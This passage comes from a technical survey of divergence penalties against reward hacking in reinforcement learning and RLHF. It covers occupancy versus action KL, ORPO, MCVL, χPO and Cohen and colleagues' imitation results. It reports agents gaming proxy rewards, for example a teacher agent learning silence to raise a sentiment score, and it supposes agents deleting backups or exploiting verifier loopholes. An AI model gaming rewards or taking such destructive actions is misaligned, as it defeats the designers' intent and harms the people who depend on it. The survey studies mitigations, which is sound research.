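Without a penalty, the learner did much worse than the reference policy in all four environments. In each environment, the best result from the proxy reward came with an occupancy penalty. Testing four occupancy penalties and only two action penalties gave occupancy an advantage, but state-action chi-squared alone beat both action penalties in every column.

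The benefit of occupancy penalties varies by environment. In the glucose environment, state-action chi-squared closes 86% of the gap between the reference policy and the policy trained on the true reward, while neither action penalty closes any of it. In traffic, state-action chi-squared closes 84% of the gap and the better action penalty closes 73%. State-only chi-squared does worse in traffic than either action penalty and barely improves on the reference policy. In the pandemic environment, the best occupancy penalty closes only 21% of the gap.

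In the tomato environment, training on the proxy reward with chi-squared occupancy penalties did better than training on the true reward. Training on the true reward must have stopped short of the best policy, since the proxy can't be a better goal. The penalty may have helped by guiding the learner toward the tomatoes that the reference policy waters.

The 2024 paper also tested stopping training early, before the learner has fully optimized the proxy. It gave this method an unrealistic advantage by choosing the stopping point with the highest true reward. Early stopping reached −9.18 in the pandemic environment, better than any penalty, though the results varied a lot between runs. In the other three environments, an occupancy penalty did better.

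### Why an action penalty misses small savings on insulin

The glucose environment shows the difference between the measures most clearly because small changes in dose add up. Suppose a simplified patient's blood glucose rises by 1 point for each missing unit, and any deviation from normal shrinks by 1% per step. The reference policy's doses vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and the learner gives 0.1 units less on average.

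| Comparison | TV | KL |
|---|---|---|
| Doses at one step | 0.04 | 0.005 |
| Glucose levels in the long run | 0.52 | 1.0 |

The learner's doses are almost impossible to tell apart from the reference policy's at any one step, but its patient's glucose ends up 10 points higher on average. Normal variation is about 7 points. The KL divergence between the glucose levels is about 200 times the divergence between the doses.

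An action penalty can stop this only if its weight is high enough to discourage a change of 0.1 units. The same weight also discourages larger changes that would help the patient, such as a better-timed dose after a meal. This fits the results, in which no weight on either action penalty gave a better median than the reference policy.

The 2024 paper illustrates the same problem in a small tomato grid with a reference policy, a desired policy and a policy that exploits the sprinkler. The sprinkler policy is closer than the desired policy to the reference policy in KL divergence between actions, so an action penalty would favor the hack. But the desired policy is closer in total variation distance between occupancies, because it and the reference policy both spend most of their time watering tomatoes.

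Laidlaw and colleagues also tested how well each divergence detects reward hacking. They divided every training run into ten segments and counted a segment as hacking if the learner had a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than the reference policy. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen hacking segment has a larger divergence than a randomly chosen non-hacking segment, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

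| Divergence | Glucose | Pandemic | Tomato | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between occupancies (KL) | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Between actions (KL) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

The difference is largest for glucose, where action penalties failed, and smallest for traffic, where they worked well. This supports the explanation that occupancy penalties do better because they respond to the right changes. It also suggests that occupancy divergence could serve as an alarm during training, though a designer would still have to choose the threshold.

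### Choosing the weight without seeing the true reward

The best weights in the results table are the ones that gave the highest true reward. A designer can't choose them this way, because the true reward is unknown. The 2024 paper proposes a rule that needs only the divergences: train with a range of weights, and choose the one at which the divergence falls most sharply compared with the next smaller weight. The idea is that a sudden fall marks the point where the learner gives up the hack. The results for the KL penalties were:

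| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomato |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Action penalty | −55.1 | −23.1 | −460 | 4.59 |
| State-only occupancy | −1.34 | −10.60 | −159 | 6.89 |
| State-action occupancy | −1.25 | −11.88 | −182 | 6.84 |

The rule chose weights that allowed reward hacking in all four environments with action penalties and in one with occupancy penalties. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the occupancy results as close to those with the best weight, but this isn't true for glucose, where the true reward was more than twice as far below zero as under the reference policy.

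A very high penalty weight isn't reliably safe either. In the glucose environment, the highest weight gave a true reward of −113 with state-action chi-squared and −119 with state-action KL, both worse than the reference policy's −72.6, even though a strong enough penalty should in principle keep the learner at the reference policy. The state-action chi-squared penalty improved on the reference policy at only three of its seven weights, those from 0.005 to 0.025.

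The highest chi-squared weight, 0.05, equals the standard deviation that the paper lists for the glucose proxy. Theorem 5.1 implies that at this weight, with any positive correlation between the rewards, a policy with a lower true return than the reference policy must also score lower on the penalized objective. The learner started as a copy of the reference policy, so these runs ended with a lower penalized score than they started with. The cause must therefore be the optimization or the estimated divergence rather than the objective itself.

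Some penalties with good medians also had failed runs. In the traffic environment, the state-only KL penalty has a median of −1.34 but a standard deviation of 25.3. Four runs near −1.3 and one near −58, which is about the score without a penalty, would produce this spread. The state-action chi-squared penalty at half its best weight has a median of −1.35 and a standard deviation of 30.3, which is consistent with reward hacking in two of five runs. A designer who trained only once could easily get a bad run.

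### When no weight favors the desired policy

All these experiments assume that some weight separates the hack from a real improvement. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested this assumption in four gridworlds:

- In Box Moving, the agent should push a box upward, but a cell at the bottom gives a false bonus of 5.
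- In Absent Supervisor, the shortest route crosses a forbidden cell, and the agent pays for using it only if a supervisor is present.
- In Tomato Watering, a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato.
- In Rocks and Diamonds, the agent should collect diamonds and avoid rocks, but a switch makes the proxy reward 10 for each rock.

They trained three policies for each gridworld. The "frozen" policy trained in a version without the hack and then stopped learning, the "hacking" policy trained on the proxy reward, and the "oracle" policy trained on the true reward. They scored each policy by its proxy return minus λ times its occupancy divergence from the frozen policy, and tested whether the oracle policy scored highest for some weight λ.

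Let G_O and G_H be the gains in proxy return of the oracle and hacking policies over the frozen policy, and let D_O and D_H be their divergences from it. The oracle policy beats the frozen policy if

λ < G_O / D_O

If the hacking policy has the higher proxy return, the oracle policy can beat it only if its own divergence is smaller and

λ > (G_H − G_O) / (D_H − D_O)

Some λ meets both conditions exactly when G_O/D_O is greater than G_H/D_H, meaning the desired policy gains more proxy return per unit of divergence than the hack does.

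The courier at the junction meets this condition. With √χ² as the divergence, always taking the towpath gains 0.48 per unit of divergence and always taking the playground route gains 0.15, so the towpath ranks first at any weight between 0.11 and 0.48. But if the reference policy took the towpath as rarely as the playground route, both would have the same divergence, and the playground route would rank higher at every weight because it is faster.

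In the gridworlds, such a weight often didn't exist. The trained networks estimate the value of each action, so Opryshko and colleagues had to turn these values into action probabilities. One method made higher-valued actions more likely ("softmax"), and the other chose the highest-valued action except for a random one 5% of the time. The table gives the percentage of ten training runs in which some weight worked.

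| Action probabilities | Divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% random | √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Even these figures are generous in one way, because each run could use a different weight. But Opryshko and colleagues compared three finished policies without running ORPO. ORPO can settle on a policy between them, as it does at the junction, and still improve a lot on the reference policy. The results therefore show that ORPO would often miss the best policy, but not that it would hack the reward or fail to improve.

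The large differences between the two ways of adding randomness are another reason for caution. Randomness determines how often the frozen policy visits places it normally avoids, and the divergences depend heavily on those visits.

The tomato results seem to contradict the success that Laidlaw and colleagues had in a similar grid. Differences between the reference policies probably explain much of the difference in results. Laidlaw and colleagues used a well-trained policy with some random actions, so the learner could improve mainly by dropping them. The frozen policy had learned in a different version of the environment, and Opryshko and colleagues note that such policies transfer imperfectly. An occupancy penalty works best when good behavior is already close to the reference policy.

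Opryshko and colleagues made this comparison to support a rival method, Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL). Before the learner uses a new experience, MCVL runs two short trial trainings, one with the experience and one without it. It then scores the resulting policies with the learner's existing reward and value estimates, and rejects the experience if including it lowers the score. MCVL did about as well as the oracle policy in all four gridworlds and in three robot simulations, without penalizing departures from a reference policy.

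But MCVL needs initial data that contain no reward hacking. For the gridworlds, these data came from versions with the loophole removed, which a designer can build only after identifying the loophole. In Tomato Watering, MCVL also needed a model of the environment that the bucket couldn't distort. In five of the seven tasks, a learner using a reward model trained only on the initial data did as well as the oracle policy. Much of the protection therefore seems to come from the initial data, and rejecting experiences seems to matter mainly where the reward model is wrong.

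### Training against the worst possible reward

Liu and colleagues keep the reference policy and the assumed correlation r but change the objective. In their method, max-min policy optimization, an imagined opponent chooses the true reward from all those that have correlation r with the proxy, picking the one that is worst for the current policy. The learner then improves its policy under that reward, and the process repeats.

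The opponent's choice has an exact formula. Let x be the proxy reward, scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and let G be the learner's gain in that reward. The worst reward, on the same scale, is

r·x − √(1−r²) · (w − 1 − G·x) / √(χ² − G²)

The first term is the part of the true reward that the proxy predicts. The second term lowers the reward where the learner has increased its visits more than the proxy explains, and raises it where the learner has cut them more than the proxy explains. Averaging this reward over the learner's occupancy gives the exact worst case from the discussion of Theorem 5.1.

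The junction has three routes, so only two rewards have the required mean, standard deviation and correlation. The playground route is terrible under one, as it really is, and excellent under the other. The max-min policy protects against both by taking the playground route on 3.9% of rides and the towpath on the rest, which gives the same return under either reward. Its true return is 0.92, compared with 0.89 for ORPO's best policy. A small amount of reward hacking remains because the correlation alone isn't enough to determine which reward is the real one.

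A second version applies to rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and it lets the opponent choose only the weights. This makes the worst reward easier to understand. A courier firm could see, for instance, that its policy is vulnerable mainly to a reward that penalizes sharp braking. The policy is still a neural network and no easier to interpret.

Liu and colleagues report that both versions of their method had better worst-case returns than ORPO in all five environments they tested. Over a wide range of correlations between the proxy and the true reward, their policies also had higher average rewards and varied less. The worst-case result is less surprising, because their method maximizes worst-case return itself, while ORPO maximizes a looser bound on it. The averages are stronger evidence because they include rewards other than the worst one.

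The method depends even more than ORPO on accurate occupancy estimates, which Liu and colleagues stress are essential for robustness. The method's penalty contains the difference χ² − G², so an error in either estimate can matter a lot when the two are close. For the courier's best policy, the two are equal, so any difference the program finds is estimation error.

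## 2023 to 2026: language models, where the state is the text so far

A language model is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model to write replies that people prefer, usually with an action penalty to keep it from exploiting mistakes in the reward. For single replies, the choice between penalizing actions and penalizing occupancy matters much less than it did for traffic or insulin.

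### The penalty in RLHF

RLHF usually starts with a model that has learned by imitation to answer requests, which becomes the reference policy. People compare pairs of its replies to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, then learns a score R that predicts their choices. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, give the standard formula for two replies y and y′:

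Pr(people prefer y) = exp R(y) / ( exp R(y) + exp R(y′) )

If y scores 1 point higher than y′, people should prefer it 73% of the time. The language model then trains to maximize

average of R − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where β is the weight of the penalty. For each prompt, the best policy is

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( R(y)/β ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take the logarithm of this formula, solve for R and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

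β log Z − β · KL(π‖π\*)

Only the second term depends on the policy, and it is largest when π equals π\*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference policy as a prior belief and the reward as evidence, so π\* is the updated belief. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes π\* as an exponential tilt of the reference policy.

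A reply with zero probability under the reference policy therefore stays at zero, but an unlikely reply can become common. With β = 0.05, a reward 1 point higher than another reply's multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring reply over the other by e²⁰, or about 485 million. If that extra point is an error in the reward model, the penalty offers little protection.

### Why the two measures coincide for a reply

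Suppose the whole reply counts as one action. The state is then the prompt, and the model has no influence on which prompt it receives. Its occupancy measure is

μ(s, a) = d₀(s) · π(a | s)

where d₀ is the distribution of prompts. When one occupancy is divided by another, d₀ cancels and leaves the ratio of reply probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues use this to prove that occupancy divergence and action divergence are equal (Lemma A.6). The result covers KL, chi-squared and any other divergence that averages a function of this ratio.

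If each token counts as a separate action, the KL divergence between occupancies still equals the sum of the per-token KL divergences. In the towpath example, the occupancy KL was smaller than the sum of the per-step values, because you can't tell from a rider's last step in the water when the rider fell in. With text, you can read every earlier action from the last state, because it includes all the previous tokens. Laidlaw and colleagues prove the equality (Lemma A.7) for environments where every action has one fixed result and only one sequence of actions leads to each state.

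An average KL divergence of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 500-token reply. The equality is specific to KL. Per-token chi-squared divergences compound, as they did for whole trajectories, so a chi-squared penalty has to compare whole replies to have the guarantee of Theorem 5.1.

### Chi-squared and KL in an RLHF experiment

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two penalties on a 1.4-billion-parameter language model. The proxy was a 70-million-parameter reward model trained on recorded preferences, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the true reward. Training without a penalty lowered the true reward from the reference policy's 16.37 to 9.16. The table gives the median of five runs at each penalty weight.

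| Penalty weight | Chi-squared | KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00008 | 9.20 | 8.80 |
| 0.00025 | 14.05 | 9.48 |
| 0.0008 | 16.94 | 8.84 |
| 0.0025 | 16.84 | 14.22 |
| 0.008 | 16.71 | 12.73 |
| 0.025 | 16.59 | 16.81 |
| 0.08 | 16.43 | 16.52 |
| 0.25 | 16.22 | 16.33 |
| 0.8 | 16.13 | 16.25 |

With each at its best weight, chi-squared reached 16.94, only slightly higher than KL's 16.81. The larger advantage of chi-squared is that it is easier to tune. It improved on the reference policy at five weights spanning a factor of 100, while KL did so at only two neighboring weights.

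Laidlaw and colleagues also had another language model, GPT-4o mini, choose between the trained model's replies and the reference policy's. At the best weights, the median win rate was 52.8% for chi-squared and 51.5% for KL, so neither penalty allowed much improvement. One of the five KL runs won only 11.9% of comparisons, which they attribute to reward hacking. Yet the true rewards of the KL runs had a standard deviation of only 0.27. If these were the same five runs, the failed one scored at most about 0.4 below the reference policy, so the "true" reward model must have failed to reflect most of the failure. That makes small differences in the table hard to trust.

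### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues make a similar recommendation because preference data covers only replies from the reference policy. The reward model is therefore accurate for replies like those but may be badly wrong elsewhere. Its accuracy on those replies also makes the correlation in Theorem 5.1 a reasonable assumption for RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if a reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's replies is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least 1 − ε.

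The method of Huang and colleagues modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO solves the formula for the best policy for the reward:

R(y) = β log z + constant, where z = π(y)/π_ref(y)

The constant is the same for both replies to a prompt, so it cancels when their rewards are compared. The language model can then train directly on people's comparisons, with β log z in place of the reward. Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) replaces log z with z + log z. The z term comes from a chi-squared penalty and the log z term from a KL penalty. Huang and colleagues keep the KL penalty because chi-squared alone can push a reply's probability to exactly zero, where the formula no longer determines the reward.

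The extra z limits how much an overrated reply's probability can grow. For rewards between 0 and 1, the KL penalty allows growth by a factor of order exp(1/β), while the combined penalty limits it to a factor of order 1 + 1/β. For β = 0.05, these expressions equal about 485 million and 21.

An example from the paper shows the effect. Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons and four possible replies:

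| Reply | Probability under the reference policy | True reward | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Excellent but rare | 0.05% | 1 | 0 |
| Bad and rare | 0.05% | 0 | 1 |
| Useless | 49.9% | 0 | 0 |

In about one data set in seven, neither rare reply appears in any comparison, so the data can't distinguish them, and the reward model may confuse them as in the table. With β = 0.05, the best policy under the KL penalty then gives the bad reply 96% of the time. Under the combined penalty, the best policy gives the bad reply 0.5% of the time and the safe one 99.4%. A larger β improves the policy under the KL penalty, but no value makes it give the safe reply more than 94% of the time, because a penalty strong enough to make the bad reply rare also preserves too many useless replies.

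Huang and colleagues prove that with n comparisons, the loss of χPO relative to any chosen policy is at most on the order of √(C/n), where C is 1 plus that policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. χPO can therefore do nearly as well as any policy whose replies the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. DPO has no such guarantee. However, the constant in the bound grows exponentially with the range of the reward, and the best β depends on quantities the designer doesn't know.

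### When the reference policy is itself an imitation

All these penalties measure distance from the reference model, but developers trust the behavior of the people that model imitates. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent can stay close to the model and still do things those people would never do.

Part of the problem is the direction of the KL divergence. Imitation makes KL(people‖model) small, and the penalty keeps KL(agent‖model) small, but neither limits KL(agent‖people). Suppose people never take a certain action, but the model takes it 1% of the time because the recordings don't rule it out. KL(people‖model) is then 0.01. If an agent copies the model exactly, KL(agent‖model) is zero, but KL(agent‖people) is infinite.

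An agent that maximizes a reward can also seek out such gaps. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the recorded behavior and gives more weight to shorter programs. For any program that predicts the people well, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and from then on predicts actions that pursue the reward. On the towpath, the event might be the first time the canal freezes. Recordings made before the event can't distinguish the two programs, so if the longer one is Δ bits longer, it keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.

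An agent can therefore wait for the event and then pursue the reward with a total KL divergence of about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, however long it acts afterwards. The program can be short because "maximize this reward" takes little code when the reward is simple. More recordings make more events familiar but barely help. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

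No real language model is an ideal imitator of this kind, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. Their agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A separate program scored how positive the student's replies were, and the agent received more reward for higher scores. Mixtral was also the reference policy, and the agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

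The agent learned to say nothing. If the student also stayed silent, the empty reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and empty turns are so short that many fit into one conversation. The agent used most of its divergence budget on the first few silences. After that, the per-token divergence was close to zero because the agent had reached a state where Mixtral, the reference policy, was also likely to stay silent.

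Cohen and colleagues consider it implausible that even one training conversation in 22,000 (about e¹⁰) contains a teacher who keeps responding to a student with silence. If they are right, the agent with a 10-nat KL budget moved further from real conversations than its budget suggests. When conversations were longer but the total budget was the same, the agent's teacher was silent about as often as in shorter ones at 10 nats and more often at 20, even though the average KL per token was lower. They therefore advise developers to watch the total KL. GPT-3.5 Turbo, another language model, rated Mixtral's teacher above the agent's in 85% of comparisons at 10 nats and 89% at 20.

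The experiment confirms that an agent can steer an imitator into simple behavior that people rarely show, with little divergence from it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't confirm that maximizing a reward is itself simple enough to require little divergence. The behavior in the experiment was silence, which is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward.

Measuring occupancy instead of actions wouldn't help, because the two KL divergences are the same for text. Chi-squared would penalize a complete switch to an unlikely behavior much more heavily, since a KL of 10 nats implies a chi-squared divergence of at least 22,025. If a behavior has probability e⁻¹⁰ under the model, a chi-squared limit of 0.25 lets the agent adopt it in only about 0.3% of conversations. But no distance from the model can show that a behavior has zero probability among real people.

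Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any still-plausible explanation of the recordings. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, an agent's KL from this imitator is never smaller than its KL from the people, so a limit on the first also limits the second. As in DAgger, people supply answers for situations that the recordings don't settle. The requests become rarer over time. Cohen and colleagues could not test the imitator because nobody yet knows how to compute it for a large language model.

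### Several turns, tools and other people

Laidlaw and colleagues expect action and occupancy divergence to differ for models that work as agents, which can run commands, edit files and send messages. Whether they differ depends on what counts as the state. If the state is the full transcript, including every tool output and every message from other people, the KL divergences still coincide. Outside responses have the same probabilities under both policies, so those probabilities cancel, and the transcript still contains its whole history.

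The two divergences differ if the state is the condition of the files, accounts and people that the agent affects, because many transcripts can leave the same files behind. Suppose an agent runs 200 commands per task, and each command has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deleting the only backup, compared with 1 in 100,000 under the reference policy. The agent also explains its work in a slightly different style, which adds 0.02 nats of action divergence per token over 10,000 tokens.

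| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance that the backup is gone at the end, reference policy | 0.2% |
| Chance that the backup is gone at the end, agent | 18% |
| Total KL from the deletions | 0.66 nats |
| Total KL from the change of style | 200 nats |

The deletions make up only 0.3% of the summed action KL, so any budget that allows the harmless change of style also allows the deletions. An occupancy penalty on the condition of the files would ignore the style and respond only to the missing backup. But the designer would have to decide in advance what the penalty covers, and a penalty on files gives no protection against a damaging email.

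A few unusual tokens can also take an agent to a state that the reference policy never reaches. For example, a short command can revoke everyone's access to an account, and the replies that follow will be unlike anything in the reference policy's records. The action penalty penalizes the command only once, like the courier's turn at the junction, and then keeps the agent close to a reference policy that may do no better in the new state. Unfamiliar states are common in long tasks. According to *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a blog post about recent research, a model that learns from another model soon reaches text that is rare or absent in the other model's recordings.

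Laidlaw and colleagues did not test their prediction about agents. Their language-model experiment used single replies, and they penalized action divergence because an occupancy penalty would have been equivalent. The argument for occupancy penalties on tool-using agents therefore rests on theory and on simulations such as the glucose and traffic environments. ORPO would also be hard to use here, because the reference policy has to carry out as many tasks as the agent in every round, and neither can practice safely on real accounts.

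Some developers are often willing to drop the explicit KL penalty when a program can check the result, as with a mathematical answer, according to the blog post *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens*. A reward based on such a check is less likely to be wrong, but if it has a loophole, no penalty on either divergence discourages the agent from exploiting it.

### On-policy distillation as DAgger for text

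Distillation trains one language model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The simplest method is behavioral cloning on text the teacher has written. *On-Policy Distillation* (Thinking Machines, 2025) describes the familiar drawback that the student learns in contexts the teacher reaches rather than those it reaches itself.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token at every point, and the student adjusts its own probabilities to match. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) calls this learning from self-generated mistakes and cites HG-DAgger. The teacher has the role of the demonstrator in DAgger, but it can label every token because it isn't limited by fatigue as a human demonstrator would be.

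By the chain rule, the two kinds of distillation minimize the same divergence in opposite directions:

cloning: KL(teacher‖student), averaged over the teacher's texts

on-policy distillation: KL(student‖teacher), averaged over the student's texts

Both divergences reach zero if the student can copy the teacher exactly. A smaller student usually can't, and the direction of the divergence then matters, as it did for the racing driver and the obstacle. Cloning makes the student cover everything the teacher might write, while on-policy distillation lets it concentrate on the part it can reproduce. The on-policy distillation objective is the RLHF objective with the reward removed and the teacher as the reference policy.

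Several recent models use the method. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra with more than ten specialized teachers, each giving feedback on the student's own text. The method is appealing because a teacher scores every token, while reinforcement learning often gives one reward for a whole attempt.

Estimates of the computing saved vary widely. Hugging Face cites a report on the Qwen3 models that found better results with about a tenth of the computing hours of reinforcement learning. McKay, in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, reports 70% accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition after 1,800 hours of processor time, compared with 17,920 for reinforcement learning. This is also a factor of ten, not the 30 in the headline, and the hours may come from Qwen3 rather than Thinking Machines' own experiment.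 *On Policy Distillation* gives a factor of 50 to 100 for the Thinking Machines method. These figures probably don't compare the same quantities, so they suggest that the saving is large but don't establish its exact size.

The labels are useful only if the teacher has something to teach in the student's states. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper, finds that the student and teacher need compatible ways of thinking, and that the teacher must have abilities new to the student, not just a higher test score. *On Policy Distillation* also reports that the usual token-by-token estimate of the divergence is brittle in long tasks.

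### Do long answers have to fail?

In 2023, the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that models that write one token at a time are bound to fail at long answers. If each token has a probability e of making the answer wrong, an answer of n tokens is right with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.001, this is 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.005% for 10,000. Like the formula for the rider who can't get out of the canal, this one assumes that errors are independent and permanent.

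Neither assumption has to hold for text. A model can notice a mistake in a calculation and correct it, or run a program, see that it fails and fix it. If errors still occur at a rate of 0.001 per token, but a model that is off course has a 10% chance of recovering at each token, it is on course 99% of the time, however long the answer. Errors can also come in clusters. If 1,000-token answers contain one error on average and errors are independent, 37% of answers have none. If errors come in clusters of ten, with the same average, about 90% have none.

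The error rate also changes from model to model. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, about the longest time its tasks can measure reliably.

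If LeCun's formula applied to each minute of human work, the error rate would have fallen from 18% per minute for GPT-4 to less than 0.08% for Claude Mythos Preview. The measurements show that writing one token at a time has not limited models to short tasks. They can't show whether models make fewer errors or correct more of them, and the longer tasks differ from the short ones in other ways besides length.

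An agent with a 50% success rate still fails half the time. The formula also remains a reasonable warning about actions that nobody can undo. If each command has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deleting the only backup, the agent will almost certainly delete it within 10,000 commands, however good it is at correcting its other mistakes.
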